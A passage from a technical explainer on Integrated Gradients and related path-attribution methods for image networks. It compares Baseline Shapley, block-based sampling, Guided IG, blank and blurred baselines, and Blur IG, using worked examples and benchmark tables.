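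Under symmetric monotonicity, if the slope for one input is never greater than the slope for another anywhere between the baseline and the image, the first input cannot receive more attribution per unit of change than the second. This applies even if the inputs belong to different networks. In the example of (x_1 + x_2)³, both inputs always have the same slope, so they must receive the same amount per unit. Each receives 36 per unit, since 180/5 and 36/1 are both 36.

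The last theorem starts from products of powers, such as x_1¹⁰⁰·x_2, with a baseline of zeros. IG divides such a product's score in proportion to the exponents, so x_1 gets 100/101 of the score and x_2 gets 1/101. The Taylor series of a smooth function is a sum of such products, so the attributions for the products determine those for the function.

A family of methods satisfies the familiar axioms, so these theorems are only as persuasive as their distinctive ones. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method and suggest using the distinctive axioms to decide when IG is appropriate.

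### No theorem chooses the baseline

All of these theorems take the baseline as given. The user supplies the baseline x′ along with the image, and the axioms describe how attributions should behave for that choice. Affine scale invariance requires only that the user convert the baseline along with the image, and proportionality applies only when the baseline is zero.

The score x_1·x_2² shows how much this leaves open. For the input (1, 1), IG gives these attributions with three different baselines:

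| Baseline | Baseline's score | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three baselines score 0, and IG satisfies every axiom in each case. Someone who wanted x_1 to look irrelevant, or solely responsible, could choose a baseline that gives that result without violating any axiom.

### Baseline Shapley

Even with the baseline fixed, the corrected theorem allows any average over monotone paths. The best-known is Baseline Shapley (BShap), which applies the ordinary Shapley value to the numbers in an image. The value of a coalition S is the score of a composite image that takes the numbers in S from the photograph and the rest from the baseline. Each order of switching the numbers from baseline to photograph gives a path along the edges of a box that has the baseline and the photograph at opposite corners, whereas IG follows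 the straight line between those corners.

In the worked example x_1·x_2², BShap is the calculation that gave each input 1/2, whereas IG gave 1/3 and 2/3.

Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, prove that BShap satisfies completeness and all seven axioms in the table, just as IG does. They then use the literature on cost sharing to distinguish the two methods. One difference is ordinality, which Yves Sprumont studied in 1998. It requires attributions to stay the same when one measures an input on any other increasing scale, even a curved one. BShap satisfies this but IG does not. If one measures x_2 by its square, u = x_2², the score x_1·x_2² becomes x_1·u, and the IG attributions change from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/2 and 1/2. Most image files store brightness on a curved scale rather than in proportion to the amount of light.

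BShap and IG also differ on demand monotonicity, which Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin examined in 1999. It requires that if raising an input never lowers the score, raising it never lowers that input's own attribution. BShap satisfies this, but IG can violate it. In one example, the score is min(x_1, x_2), the baseline is (0, 0) and x_2 = 1. At x_1 = 0.9, x_1 is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline, so IG gives it the entire score of 0.9. At x_1 = 1.1, x_2 is the smaller input all along the line, so IG gives x_1 nothing. BShap attributes 0.45 to x_1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

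This example also shows that IG can be unstable. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in networks with ReLU or max functions, a small change in the image may cause a disproportionately large change in the attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same function to compare the methods at (5, 1), but their BShap figures of 2.5 and −1.5 do not follow from their definition, which gives each input 1/2.

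BShap, in turn, fails proportionality and symmetric monotonicity. For (x_1 + x_2)³ at (5, 1), x_1 adds 125 if it switches first and 215 if it switches second, so it receives the average, 170. By the same calculation, x_2 receives 46. Per unit of change, x_1 receives 34 and x_2 receives 46, although the function has the same slope in both inputs everywhere.

Sundararajan and Najmi present a uniqueness theorem for BShap, based on demand monotonicity, but Schut and colleagues note that the pair did not address networks whose scores can fall or have corners. Sundararajan and Najmi also point out that, with a black baseline, IG runs the network on darker versions of the photograph, while BShap runs it on mixtures of photograph and black pixels, which are less realistic.

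### Moving pixels in blocks

BShap also takes far too long to compute exactly. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 3.2 × 10¹⁹³⁰ possible orders. Sampling random orders makes it feasible for small images, but it remains very slow for large ones. Schut and colleagues propose Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, which includes both BShap and IG as special cases:

1. Put all n numbers in the image in a random order, and cut the order into blocks of m numbers.
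2. Start from the baseline. Move the first block to its image values along a straight line, while all other numbers stay where they are, and compute IG for this move. Only the numbers in the block receive attributions.
3. Keep the first block at its image values and move the second block in the same way. Continue until the whole image is in place.
4. Do this for every possible order, and average the results.

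When each block contains one number, each move switches only that number, and its IG attribution is the change in the score. The result is BShap. When one block contains all the numbers, the only move goes straight from the baseline to the image, and the result is IG. Completeness holds for any block size, because the attributions within a block add up to the change in score during that block's move.

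Suppose an image consists of four numbers, all ones, and the baseline is all zeros. The score is x_1·x_2², so x_3 and x_4 have no effect. Each block contains two numbers. In a third of the orders, x_1 and x_2 are in the same block and receive 1/3 and 2/3, as in IG. In the rest, they are in different blocks and receive 1/2 each on average, as in BShap. Averaged over all orders, x_1 gets 4/9 and x_2 gets 5/9, between the IG and BShap values. When eight blocks divide a large image, any two pixels share a block only about one time in eight, which helps explain why a few blocks may be enough to come close to BShap.

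For their image maps, Schut and colleagues used 1,024 random orders with eight blocks each. Instead of computing the full integral for a block, they took the slopes at one random point on its line, so each order needed only eight gradient calculations. They measured the time for a single order on two ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, using one graphics processor:

| Method | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
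|---|---|---|
| Sampled BShap | 695.6 s | 6,064 s |
| 128 blocks | 3.70 s | 4.48 s |
| 8 blocks | 0.23 s | 0.28 s |
| 1 block (sampled IG) | 0.02 s | 0.04 s |

The difference is so large because sampled BShap runs the network once for each of the 150,528 numbers in ResNet50's input. At these speeds, 1,024 orders take just under four minutes with eight blocks and more than eight days with sampled BShap. IG still takes much less computation, since Schut and colleagues used 256 gradient calculations for an IG map and 8,192 for a map with eight blocks.

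Schut and colleagues used Fashion MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, to test how close the blocks come to BShap. Their reference for 40 of the pictures was BShap approximated with 10,000 random orders. Maps with eight or more blocks came very close to it. With a single block, which amounts to IG, the squared error was always more than 1.1 times the sum of squares of the reference map. A map of zeros would have been closer, since its ratio is exactly 1. The choice between IG and BShap therefore matters a great deal for this network. The evidence is weaker on ImageNet, where a reference of this quality would have taken too long to compute and they had to use others, such as BShap sampled with 30 or 100 orders.

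The exact method satisfies all the axioms, but with a limited number of samples, completeness, sensitivity and symmetry hold only on average. Schut and colleagues illustrate this with ReLU(x) as x goes from −2 to 1. The score rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at the midpoint, −0.5, is 0, so a single sample there gives an attribution of 0.

Satisfying the axioms does not make a method good at every task. An impossibility theorem shows that methods with linearity and completeness can do no better than random guessing at certain tasks. Schut and colleagues cite their method's low deletion scores as evidence that this limitation is not universal.

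### Guided IG

IG maps often look speckled, with positive and negative attributions side by side in areas of almost uniform colour. Several methods try to reduce this by changing the path, for example by gradually sharpening a blurred copy of the photograph. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) proposed a path that depends on both the photograph and the network.

They traced part of the speckle to large gradients on irrelevant pixels along the straight line. In one photograph, the score barely changed after α = 0.3, but the gradients remained large to the end. These gradients tend to be similar at successive steps, so they add up to sizeable attributions instead of cancelling out as they would if they varied at random.

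Guided IG is designed to avoid moving pixels while their slopes are large. At each step, it computes the gradient. Of the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the photograph, it then moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes towards those values. The attributions are slopes multiplied by movements, as in IG. Each step depends on the previous one, so a computer cannot process the steps for one image in parallel, whereas it can with IG.

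The path may stray far from the straight line and pass through images unlike those the network was trained on. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues include an option to force the path through evenly spaced points on the line, which they call anchors. They suggest 20 anchors as a reasonable default, and using more brings the result closer to IG.

One of their tests measured how well the highest attributions matched regions that people had marked in the images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. With a black baseline and an Inception network on ImageNet, IG scored 0.655 and Guided IG without anchors scored 0.712. On a network that detects diabetic eye disease, IG scored 0.833, while Guided IG scored 0.619 without anchors and 0.863 with 20 anchors. This test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. On Open Images, another collection of photographs, even a simple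 edge detector scored higher than IG, 0.606 to 0.557.

Another test, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, did not rely on human judgement. They followed a path from a photograph through two random points and back to the same photograph, and argued that every pixel's attribution over this round trip should be zero. On three networks, Guided IG's squared error was between a fifth and a little over a quarter of IG's. But a method that gave every pixel zero on every path would have no error, so a method can also score well by giving small attributions.

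Because Guided IG follows a monotone path, it satisfies completeness, sensitivity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity. Kapishnikov and colleagues also claim that it satisfies implementation invariance and, for any given network, symmetry. They leave additivity, which is part of linearity, for further study.

Additivity fails, at least when one number moves at a time, as a small example shows. Take the score x_1·x_2 + 2x_1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The slope in x_2 is smaller at the start, so x_2 moves first and receives 0, and x_1 then receives 3. For x_1·x_2 + 2x_2, the order is reversed, so x_1 receives 0 and x_2 receives 3. Subtracting the first score from the second gives 2x_2 − 2x_1, for which every path attributes −2 to x_1 and 2 to x_2. Subtracting the attributions instead gives −3 to x_1 and 3 to x_2. This is consistent with the corrected uniqueness theorem, which requires the choice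 of paths to be independent of the network.

Guided IG also violates affine scale invariance. It ranks pixels by their raw slopes, so changing the units of one colour channel can change which pixels move first, and therefore the attributions. People sometimes combine Guided IG with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the photograph. Schut and colleagues note that nobody has proven that the axioms of IG still hold for this combination.

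## Blank baselines: black, white and grey

Since the axioms do not determine the baseline, many users of IG start, by convention, from an image of a single colour, usually black. A blank baseline is convenient because it requires no extra data or settings and is the same for every photograph. Its main defect is that pixels that match the baseline get no attribution.

### Why black became the default

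The convention of using a black baseline goes back to Sundararajan and colleagues, who in 2017 recommended a baseline with a score near zero. They also wanted it to convey "a complete absence of signal", so that whatever appears in the map comes from the photograph. They thought a black image met both conditions in object recognition, and used one for their ImageNet network and for the network that grades diabetic eye disease.

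"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges that an image of random noise also contains no objects, but notes that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. That argument is about how the map looks rather than what the network computes. The paper gives a better argument for text networks, where the baseline replaces the numbers representing each word with zeros. Training tends to give unimportant words numbers close to zero, which makes zero a neutral value. The paper describes no similar process that would make black neutral for an image network.

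Running the network once on the baseline shows whether its score is near zero, but whether the image conveys an absence of signal is a matter of judgement. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a paper on medical images, calls the near-zero condition "basic missingness" and argues that it is not enough. An image of zeros or noise may score near zero, but such images never appear as plausible inputs to a medical network. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) similarly objects that black is a statistical outlier for most pretrained image networks, and that random noise is no better in this respect.

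### Pixels that match the baseline

Because IG multiplies each average slope by x_i − x′_i, a pixel that matches the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however strongly the network responds to its colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the map made with a black baseline does not highlight the whale's black parts. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose black pixels very likely help the network to recognise it. Changing the baseline to another colour gives pixels of that colour zero attribution instead, because any constant baseline makes its own pixel value unimportant by definition (*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, 2019).

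*Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for photographs of skin lesions because black is strongly associated with melanoma. With a black baseline, the darkest parts of a lesion would receive almost no attribution, although a doctor checking the network might want to look there first.

With a black baseline, a pixel's attribution is proportional to its brightness for a given average slope. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, a pixel with a value of 0.05 gets one twentieth of the attribution of a white pixel with the same average slope. A white baseline has the opposite bias. Both biases apply to each colour channel separately. A pure red pixel has no green or blue, so with a black baseline it can receive attribution only through its red channel, even if the network recognises red partly by the lack of the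 other two.

A network with two input pixels shows how the baseline determines which pixel gets the credit. Its score is (1 − x_1)·x_2, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The score is highest when pixel 1 is black and pixel 2 is white, as at the border between a killer whale's black and white patches. The image (0, 1) scores 1, while an all-black and an all-white image both score 0. Although the score depends on both pixels, each baseline leads to a map that credits only one. With a black baseline, pixel 2 receives the entire score because it is the only pixel that changes between the baseline and the image. With a white baseline, pixel 1 receives the entire score for the same reason.

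The Distill article points out that this behaviour follows from the purpose of a baseline, which is to represent missing information that a map should not highlight. Zero would be the right attribution for a black pixel if black meant that nothing was there, but black can also be the colour of a whale or a camera. An attribution of zero can therefore mean either that the network ignores a pixel or that the pixel matches the baseline, and the map alone does not show which.

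### Three baselines for three pixels

A linear model makes it easy to compare blank baselines, because its slopes are the same everywhere. Suppose an image has three pixels and the score is

F = −2x_1 + x_2 + x_3.

The image (0, 0.5, 1) has one black, one grey and one white pixel, and it scores 1.5. Each pixel's IG attribution is its weight times its difference from the baseline. With a white baseline, for example, pixel 1 has an attribution of −2 × (0 − 1) = 2.

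| Baseline | Baseline's score | Pixel 1 (black) | Pixel 2 (grey) | Pixel 3 (white) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| White (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The weights add up to 0, so every uniform image scores exactly 0 and satisfies the near-zero rule. All three maps are also complete, so neither the near-zero rule nor completeness gives a reason to prefer one of them. Yet pixel 3 has the highest attribution with a black baseline, and pixel 1 has the highest with a white or grey one. Pixel 2's attribution is positive with a black baseline, negative with a white one and zero with a grey one.

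The maps disagree because they compare the image with different baselines. The model's output rises as pixel 1 gets darker, so a black pixel there receives an attribution of 2 against a white baseline and 0 against a black one. This model is fully known, so the disagreement does not come from a poor understanding of the network.

Mucsányi and colleagues contrast the black camera with a linear model, where they regard zero as the true contribution of a feature whose value is zero. The camera example suggests that this is right only if zero means the feature is absent. When zero is just one shade among many, a linear model has the same problem.

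### Five baselines for one toucan

Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison with a real network, ResNet50, and a photograph of a toucan that has a black region and an almost white one. They used five baselines:

- black
- white
- zeros after normalisation, which correspond to the average colour of the training images
- random noise covering the full range of colours
- a heavily blurred copy of the photograph.

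The network gave "toucan" a probability of less than 0.5% on all five baselines, but the IG maps looked different for each one. So did the maps from Schut and colleagues' own method, which moves pixels in blocks. Completeness implies that the total attributions in the five IG maps differ by less than half a percentage point, so the maps differ almost entirely in how the attribution is divided among the pixels.

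A baseline can easily have such a low score. The probabilities of the 1,000 ImageNet classes add up to 1, so at most 200 classes can have a probability of 0.5% or more. Any image, even a photograph of a bus, therefore scores below 0.5% for at least 800 classes. Schut and colleagues also attribute the low scores to the large number of classes.

The near-zero rule excludes more baselines when there are few classes, but it may then be impossible to satisfy for every class. If a network only distinguishes "malignant" from "benign", a baseline with a probability near 0 for one class has a probability near 1 for the other, so no single baseline can satisfy the rule for both.

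### Black and zero

Programmers often create a baseline by filling an array with zeros. This gives a black image if the zeros are put in before normalisation but, as Mucsányi and colleagues note, usually a grey one if they are put in afterwards. Most image classifiers normalise their input by subtracting the average value of each colour channel over the training images and usually dividing by the standard deviation. If the average is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.22, black becomes (0 − 0.45)/0.22, or about −2.05, white becomes 2.5, and 0 stands for the average.

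The literature often treats black and zero as the same thing. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* describes the zero baseline for images as a fully black image. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives "the black image or the zero input" as examples of the usual baseline, and offers a possible justification for zero. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a function such as ReLU. If all the biases are zero and the functions turn 0 into 0, an input of zeros produces zeros in every layer and in the final output. The output is often close to zero even when the biases are not, so the paper describes zero as a reasonable but arbitrary choice.

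That reasoning applies to the values that reach the first layer, so in a network that normalises its input, it supports a grey baseline rather than a black one. It also applies to logits, not probabilities, because the softmax turns a thousand logits of 0 into probabilities of 0.001 each.

An array of zeros is easily mistaken for a black image when a program shifts the pixel values. Suppose the program subtracts 0.5 from every pixel in the three-pixel model before computing the score, so the image becomes (−0.5, 0, 0.5). Because the weights add up to 0, the same formula still gives every picture its original score, which is 1.5 for this image. But an array of zeros now represents mid-grey, and using it as the baseline changes the map from (0, 0.5, 1) to (1, 0, 0.5). To keep the old map, the user must subtract 0.5 from the black baseline as well.

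*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) tested how several attribution methods respond when a constant is added to a network's input. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave different maps for the original and shifted inputs. For IG, the result depended on the baseline and the type of shift. Anyone who reports a "zero baseline" should therefore specify whether the zeros come before or after normalisation.

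### Averaging black and white

Black and white baselines each miss one colour, so a natural remedy is to compute both maps and average them. Schut and colleagues report that XRAI, a 2019 method that ranks regions of an image instead of single pixels, originally used this average. Averaging works well for the two-pixel network that detects a black pixel next to a white one. The map from the black baseline gives all the credit to the white pixel, and the map from the white baseline gives it all to the black pixel, so the average gives each pixel half. The attributions in an averaged map add up to the image's score minus the mean score of the two baselines.

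The drawback is that averaging can weaken or remove the attribution of grey pixels. In the three-pixel model, averaging the black and white maps gives (1, 0, 0.5), the same map as a mid-grey baseline. The grey pixel gets zero because its attributions of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel. In any linear model, averaging the maps for two baselines gives the same map as averaging the baselines themselves. A deep network can have different slopes along the lines from the two baselines to the image, so the cancellation may be only partial, but grey pixels can still lose attribution that they have in both maps. Black pixels get all their attribution from the white map, at half its strength.

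Averaging also doubles the computation, and the Distill article raises the question of which colours to include and why. Adding grey or red would change the map again. Averaging is more natural, according to the article, when the baselines are samples from a distribution. In deletion tests by Schut and colleagues, XRAI with black and white baselines did slightly better than XRAI with a zero baseline on one network, but worse on two others.

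### The farthest valid image

Another remedy is to choose a baseline that no pixel can match. The Distill article describes a "maximum distance" baseline, the valid image farthest from the photograph. Each colour value below 0.5 in the photograph becomes 1 in the baseline, and each value above 0.5 becomes 0. Every value then differs from its baseline by at least half the range, so the factor x_i − x′_i can no longer remove a colour from the map.

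However, this baseline depends on the photograph. It looks like a harsh negative, in which the white outline of a black camera could still be visible. The Distill article argues that because the baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, the attributions no longer explain the prediction relative to a lack of information. The baseline also conflicts with the 2017 advice that features in the map should come only from the photograph.

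In the three-pixel example, the baseline is 1 for the black pixel and 0 for the white one. The grey pixel is exactly halfway between 0 and 1, so both values are equally far from it.

| Maximum distance baseline | Baseline's score | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | −2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | −1 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Neither baseline scores near zero, so the attributions add up to much more than the image's score of 1.5. The sign of pixel 2's attribution depends entirely on how one breaks the tie. The same jump occurs between values just below and just above 0.5, so it doesn't require an exact tie, which may be rare. With a weight of 1, a pixel of 0.49 gets an attribution of −0.51 because its baseline is white, while a pixel of 0.51 gets 0.51 because its baseline is black. In a smooth grey sky, neighbouring pixels that look identical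 could have attributions with opposite signs.

### The case for black

In the preprint *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) defend the black baseline but reject the near-zero rule. They compare the baseline to the reference point for a car's speed, which people assume is something stationary, such as the road, unless someone names another. They argue that people likewise describe a picture relative to a completely black one, and that both humans and networks understand images through pixel values, whose implicit starting point is 0.

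They believe the choice of baseline should depend only on the input, because it is almost impossible to work backwards from a desired output to an image that produces it. Their main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in a photograph and outputs a class score and box coordinates for each. When they gave it a completely black image, it still produced boxes and class scores. They think the rule that a baseline's output should be near zero seemed to work for classifiers mainly because the softmax pushes the probabilities of most classes close to zero. Box coordinates do not go through a softmax.

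Cui and Fan conclude from these detections that a map explains the difference between two outputs, so the explanation must include the output for the baseline. A reader could instead take the detections as evidence that black is not neutral. Suppose a box's left edge is at 120 pixels for a photograph of a cat and at 300 for the black image. The attributions add up to −180 and explain why the edge is 180 pixels further left than in the black image, rather than why it is at 120. Cui and Fan print the relevant figures under their example maps, which would be good practice with any baseline.

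Cui and Fan's case for black is less convincing. In a drawing on white paper, most people would see white as the empty colour. They use "all-zero" and "completely black" interchangeably, which is correct only before normalisation. They judge maps by how closely the attributions satisfy completeness, but exact IG satisfies it with any baseline, so this test cannot favour black. They also accept that users may choose any image that suits their question.

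Unlike IG on pixels, their method can also give attribution to black parts of an object when the baseline is black. It applies IG to an intermediate layer of the network, moving from the layer's values for the black image to its values for the photograph. Each of these values depends on many pixels, so a black patch beside a white one can produce different values from the same patch in an all-black image, and can therefore receive attribution. The resulting map is coarser, because an intermediate layer usually has far fewer positions than the photograph has pixels.

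## Blurred baselines and paths that sharpen the image

IG can use a blurred copy of the photograph as its baseline instead of a blank image. Each pixel then starts from roughly the average colour of its surroundings, and only pixels that match that average get no attribution.

### Blur as a way to remove information

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest part of a photograph that must be deleted to stop a network from recognising the object. They first had to choose what to put in place of the deleted part. Ideally, the altered photograph would still look natural, so that the network's response reflects its normal behaviour. They tried a constant colour, random noise and a blurred version of the same region.

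Constant colours and noise can create sharp contrasts that were not in the photograph, and the network may react to those instead. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's tests with a constant colour, their program was supposed to delete a pole. It left the pole intact and drew sharp marks in the sky, which also stopped the network from recognising the image. Blur produces such artefacts less easily, although Fong and Vedaldi still had to force the deleted regions to have smooth shapes.

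*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adapted the idea for IG by using a blurred copy of the whole photograph as the baseline. Most people would agree that a blurry photograph lacks information, but that is harder to say of a black image.

### How wide a blur

The usual choice is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel at distance d has a weight proportional to exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where σ is measured in pixels. About 86% of the weight lies within a distance of 2σ. Fong and Vedaldi used a σ of 10. The Distill article used 20 in its tests and called its settings "somewhat arbitrary".

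Blurring removes fine detail first. With a σ of 10 pixels, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep less than 1% of their contrast, but stripes that repeat every 100 pixels keep 82%. With a σ of 20 pixels, the wider stripes keep 45%. A light blur may therefore leave the object recognisable, in which case the attributions account only for what the fine detail adds to the score.

Increasing σ can bring the baseline's score close to zero, but when σ is much larger than the photograph, the baseline is almost a single colour because every pixel counts about equally in every average. That colour is the photograph's average, or black if the program treats the area outside the photograph as black. The baseline is then effectively blank and has the same drawback as other blank baselines.

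### Edges get more than their share

The Distill article warns that a blurred baseline favours fine detail, because pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change when the image is blurred. The table illustrates this with a row of seven pixels that has a white bar in the middle. It compares a very wide blur with a narrow one, which averages each pixel with its two neighbours and treats pixels outside the row as black.

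| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-pixel average | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Difference from image | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Very wide blur | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| Difference from image | −3/7 | −3/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 | −3/7 | −3/7 |

Pixel 4 and both its neighbours are white, so the three-pixel average leaves it at 1. Its difference from the baseline is 0, so it gets no attribution, even if the classifier's score is simply the brightness of pixel 4. For that classifier, the image and the baseline both score 1 and every attribution is 0, so checking the baseline's score would reveal the problem. With the very wide blur, all three white pixels differ from the baseline by the same amount, so pixel 4 can receive attribution again.

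The narrow blur does have one advantage over a black baseline. Pixels 2 and 6 are black, but they differ from the blurred baseline because they are next to the bar. If a classifier relies on the contrast between pixels 2 and 3, both can therefore receive attribution.

A Gaussian blur can nearly reproduce the centre of an object, though never exactly. Take a disc of one colour on a plain background and a σ of 20 pixels. The disc's centre differs from the baseline by 61% of the contrast between disc and background if the radius is 20 pixels, 14% if it is 40, and 1% if it is 60. At the rim of the largest disc, the difference is still more than half the contrast. If the average slopes were equal at both pixels, a pixel at the rim would get about 50 times the attribution of the centre pixel. A bright outline around a plate or a road sign is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the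 outline.

### Colour survives the blur

A wider blur does not help the attributions capture the effect of overall colour. Blurring spreads brightness around without changing the total, so both baselines in the table add up to 3, just like the image. A classifier that responds only to the row's average brightness gives the image and both baselines the same score, so its attributions add up to 0 however wide the blur is.

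The same applies to each colour channel of a photograph. If a network tells lemons from limes by their colour, a blurred lemon is still yellow, and the network may still give it a high score as a lemon. The map then shows little about the feature that separates the two classes. If the network recognises an object by its outline, blurring removes the outline, so the map can show it.

For a question about colour, a grey copy of the photograph is a better baseline, because it removes the colour and keeps the shapes. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) compares several saliency maps for a photograph of a baboon. IG highlighted the pink face and bottom with a grey copy as the baseline, and the light parts with a black baseline. Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG), the paper's own method, followed the shape of the head and limbs.

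### Fading in or sharpening

Blur IG and IG from a blurred baseline follow different paths, though both can start from the same blurred copy and end at the same photograph.

IG fades from the blurred image to the photograph. Halfway along, each pixel is the average of its blurred and final values, so the sharp edges of the photograph are already there at reduced contrast. Blur IG reduces the width of the blur step by step, so every image on its path is a blurred version of the photograph and the sharpest edges appear last.

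Suppose both methods start from the very wide blur in the seven-pixel example. Halfway through the fade, the white pixels are at 0.71 and the black ones at 0.21, so the bar has crisp edges but looks faint. A sharpening path instead passes through something like the three-pixel average, where the centre of the bar is already fully white but the edges are soft.

The two routes can also divide the same total differently between pixels. If the score is x_3·x_4, the fade gives the two pixels 0.41 each. A simplified sharpening path moves straight to the three-pixel average and then straight to the image. It gives 0.50 to pixel 3 at the edge and 0.31 to pixel 4 in the centre.

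### The formula for Blur IG

Let z(q) be the photograph's value at position q, and let t = 2σ² measure the amount of blur. The blurred image is

L_t(p) = Σ_q (1/(πt)) × exp(−|p − q|²/t) × z(q),

and the attribution of the pixel at position p is

BlurIG(p) = ∫_∞^0 ∂F(L_t)/∂L_t(p) × ∂L_t(p)/∂t dt.

The first factor is the slope of the class score at the current blurred image, and the second is the rate at which the pixel changes as the blur changes. The integral runs from infinite blur to none. In practice, a program starts from a finite blur strong enough to remove all useful information and adds up the products over a series of steps.

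The second factor has a simple interpretation, since blurring follows the same equation as heat spreading through a metal plate:

∂L_t/∂t = ¼ ∇²L_t.

The Laplacian, ∇², compares a pixel with its immediate surroundings, so a pixel gets attribution at a given level of blur only if it stands out from them at that level. The centre of a large disc can gain attribution early on the path, when the disc is a soft blob, but gains almost none at the end.

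Xu and colleagues' method frees the user from choosing a baseline colour, but it still has a baseline, although they say it needs none. The path starts from a particular image, which in the limit is just the photograph's average colour, and the attributions still add up to the difference between two scores.

Xu and colleagues also argue that blur is the right way to remove information, using an axiom called causality from the theory of image scales. The axiom requires that, as the blur increases, the brightest point in any neighbourhood does not get brighter and the darkest does not get darker. Among smoothing methods that also treat all directions and scales alike, only Gaussian blur satisfies it. Fading to random noise violates it because the noise adds new bright and dark spots. They blame such spots for false highlights in an IG map of a starfish.

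The axiom concerns brightness, though, not how a network responds to it. A blurred violin recording still gave their sound classifier evidence for other classes. As the blur increased, its prediction changed from "violin" to "synthesizer" and then to "singing bowl".

Blur IG also violates some of IG's axioms. The unequal attributions for x_3·x_4 in the seven-pixel example break the symmetry axiom. Xu and colleagues argue that this axiom does not account for where pixels are and makes sense only for inputs without geometry, such as text.

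Unlike in IG, a pixel's value can also rise and then fall along a blur path. In the row (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), the pixel just left of the white one starts at 1/7 under a very wide blur, rises to 1/3 in the three-pixel average, and falls to 0 in the image. Xu and colleagues justify path methods with Friedman's 2004 theorem, but the corrected version by Lundstrom and colleagues covers only monotone paths, which excludes this one. One benefit of non-monotone paths is that a pixel with the same value in the baseline and the photograph can still get attribution if it changes in between, which is impossible with IG.

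### Which scale matters

Adding up the attributions over any part of the path gives the change in score over that range of blur. Because the path runs from coarse to fine, this change shows how much of the score depends on detail of that size.

Xu and colleagues compared an ImageNet network's attributions for a steel arch bridge and a Maltese dog. Most of the attribution for the bridge came as the blur σ fell from 6 to 3, and most of it for the dog came between 3 and 0. The two objects fill similar shares of their photographs, so size alone does not explain the difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network can recognise a bridge from its coarse structure but needs fine detail to tell one dog breed from another. IG from a blurred baseline cannot give this breakdown, because fading from the blurred image to the original adds coarse and fine detail at the same rate.

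The method can also separate frequencies in sound. For a violin recording, the attributions in the upper half of the frequencies had a positive total for the class "violin" and a negative total for "music". Xu and colleagues had expected the two maps to match, since a violin recording is also music.

### How well Blur IG did in tests

To test whether a network's predictions change naturally along a sharpening path, Xu and colleagues took 50 correctly classified photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes. For each photograph, they recorded the last wrong label on the path and measured its distance from the right label in WordNet, a tree of related concepts in which "Maltese" sits below "dog". The average distance was 8.59 steps for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG from random noise. A test of whether the true gap exceeds a quarter of a step only just passed the usual threshold (1.674 against 1.660).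 WordNet distance is also an odd way to judge labels for blurred images, because it measures similarity in meaning rather than appearance. The most common wrong label for lemons was "ping-pong ball" on the blur path and "jackfruit" on the IG path. Jackfruit is closer to lemon in the tree, but a ping-pong ball looks more like a blurry lemon.

Another test compared the maps with regions that people had marked in 9,684 ImageNet photographs and 141 retinal images. The AUC column shows how well a map ranks marked pixels above unmarked ones, where 0.5 is chance. F1 measures the overlap between the map and the marked regions, and higher is better for both.

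| Method | ImageNet, AUC | Retina, AUC | Retina, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.831 | 0.293 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| IG, black and white averaged | 0.729 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| IG, random noise | 0.709 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.249 |
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.285 |

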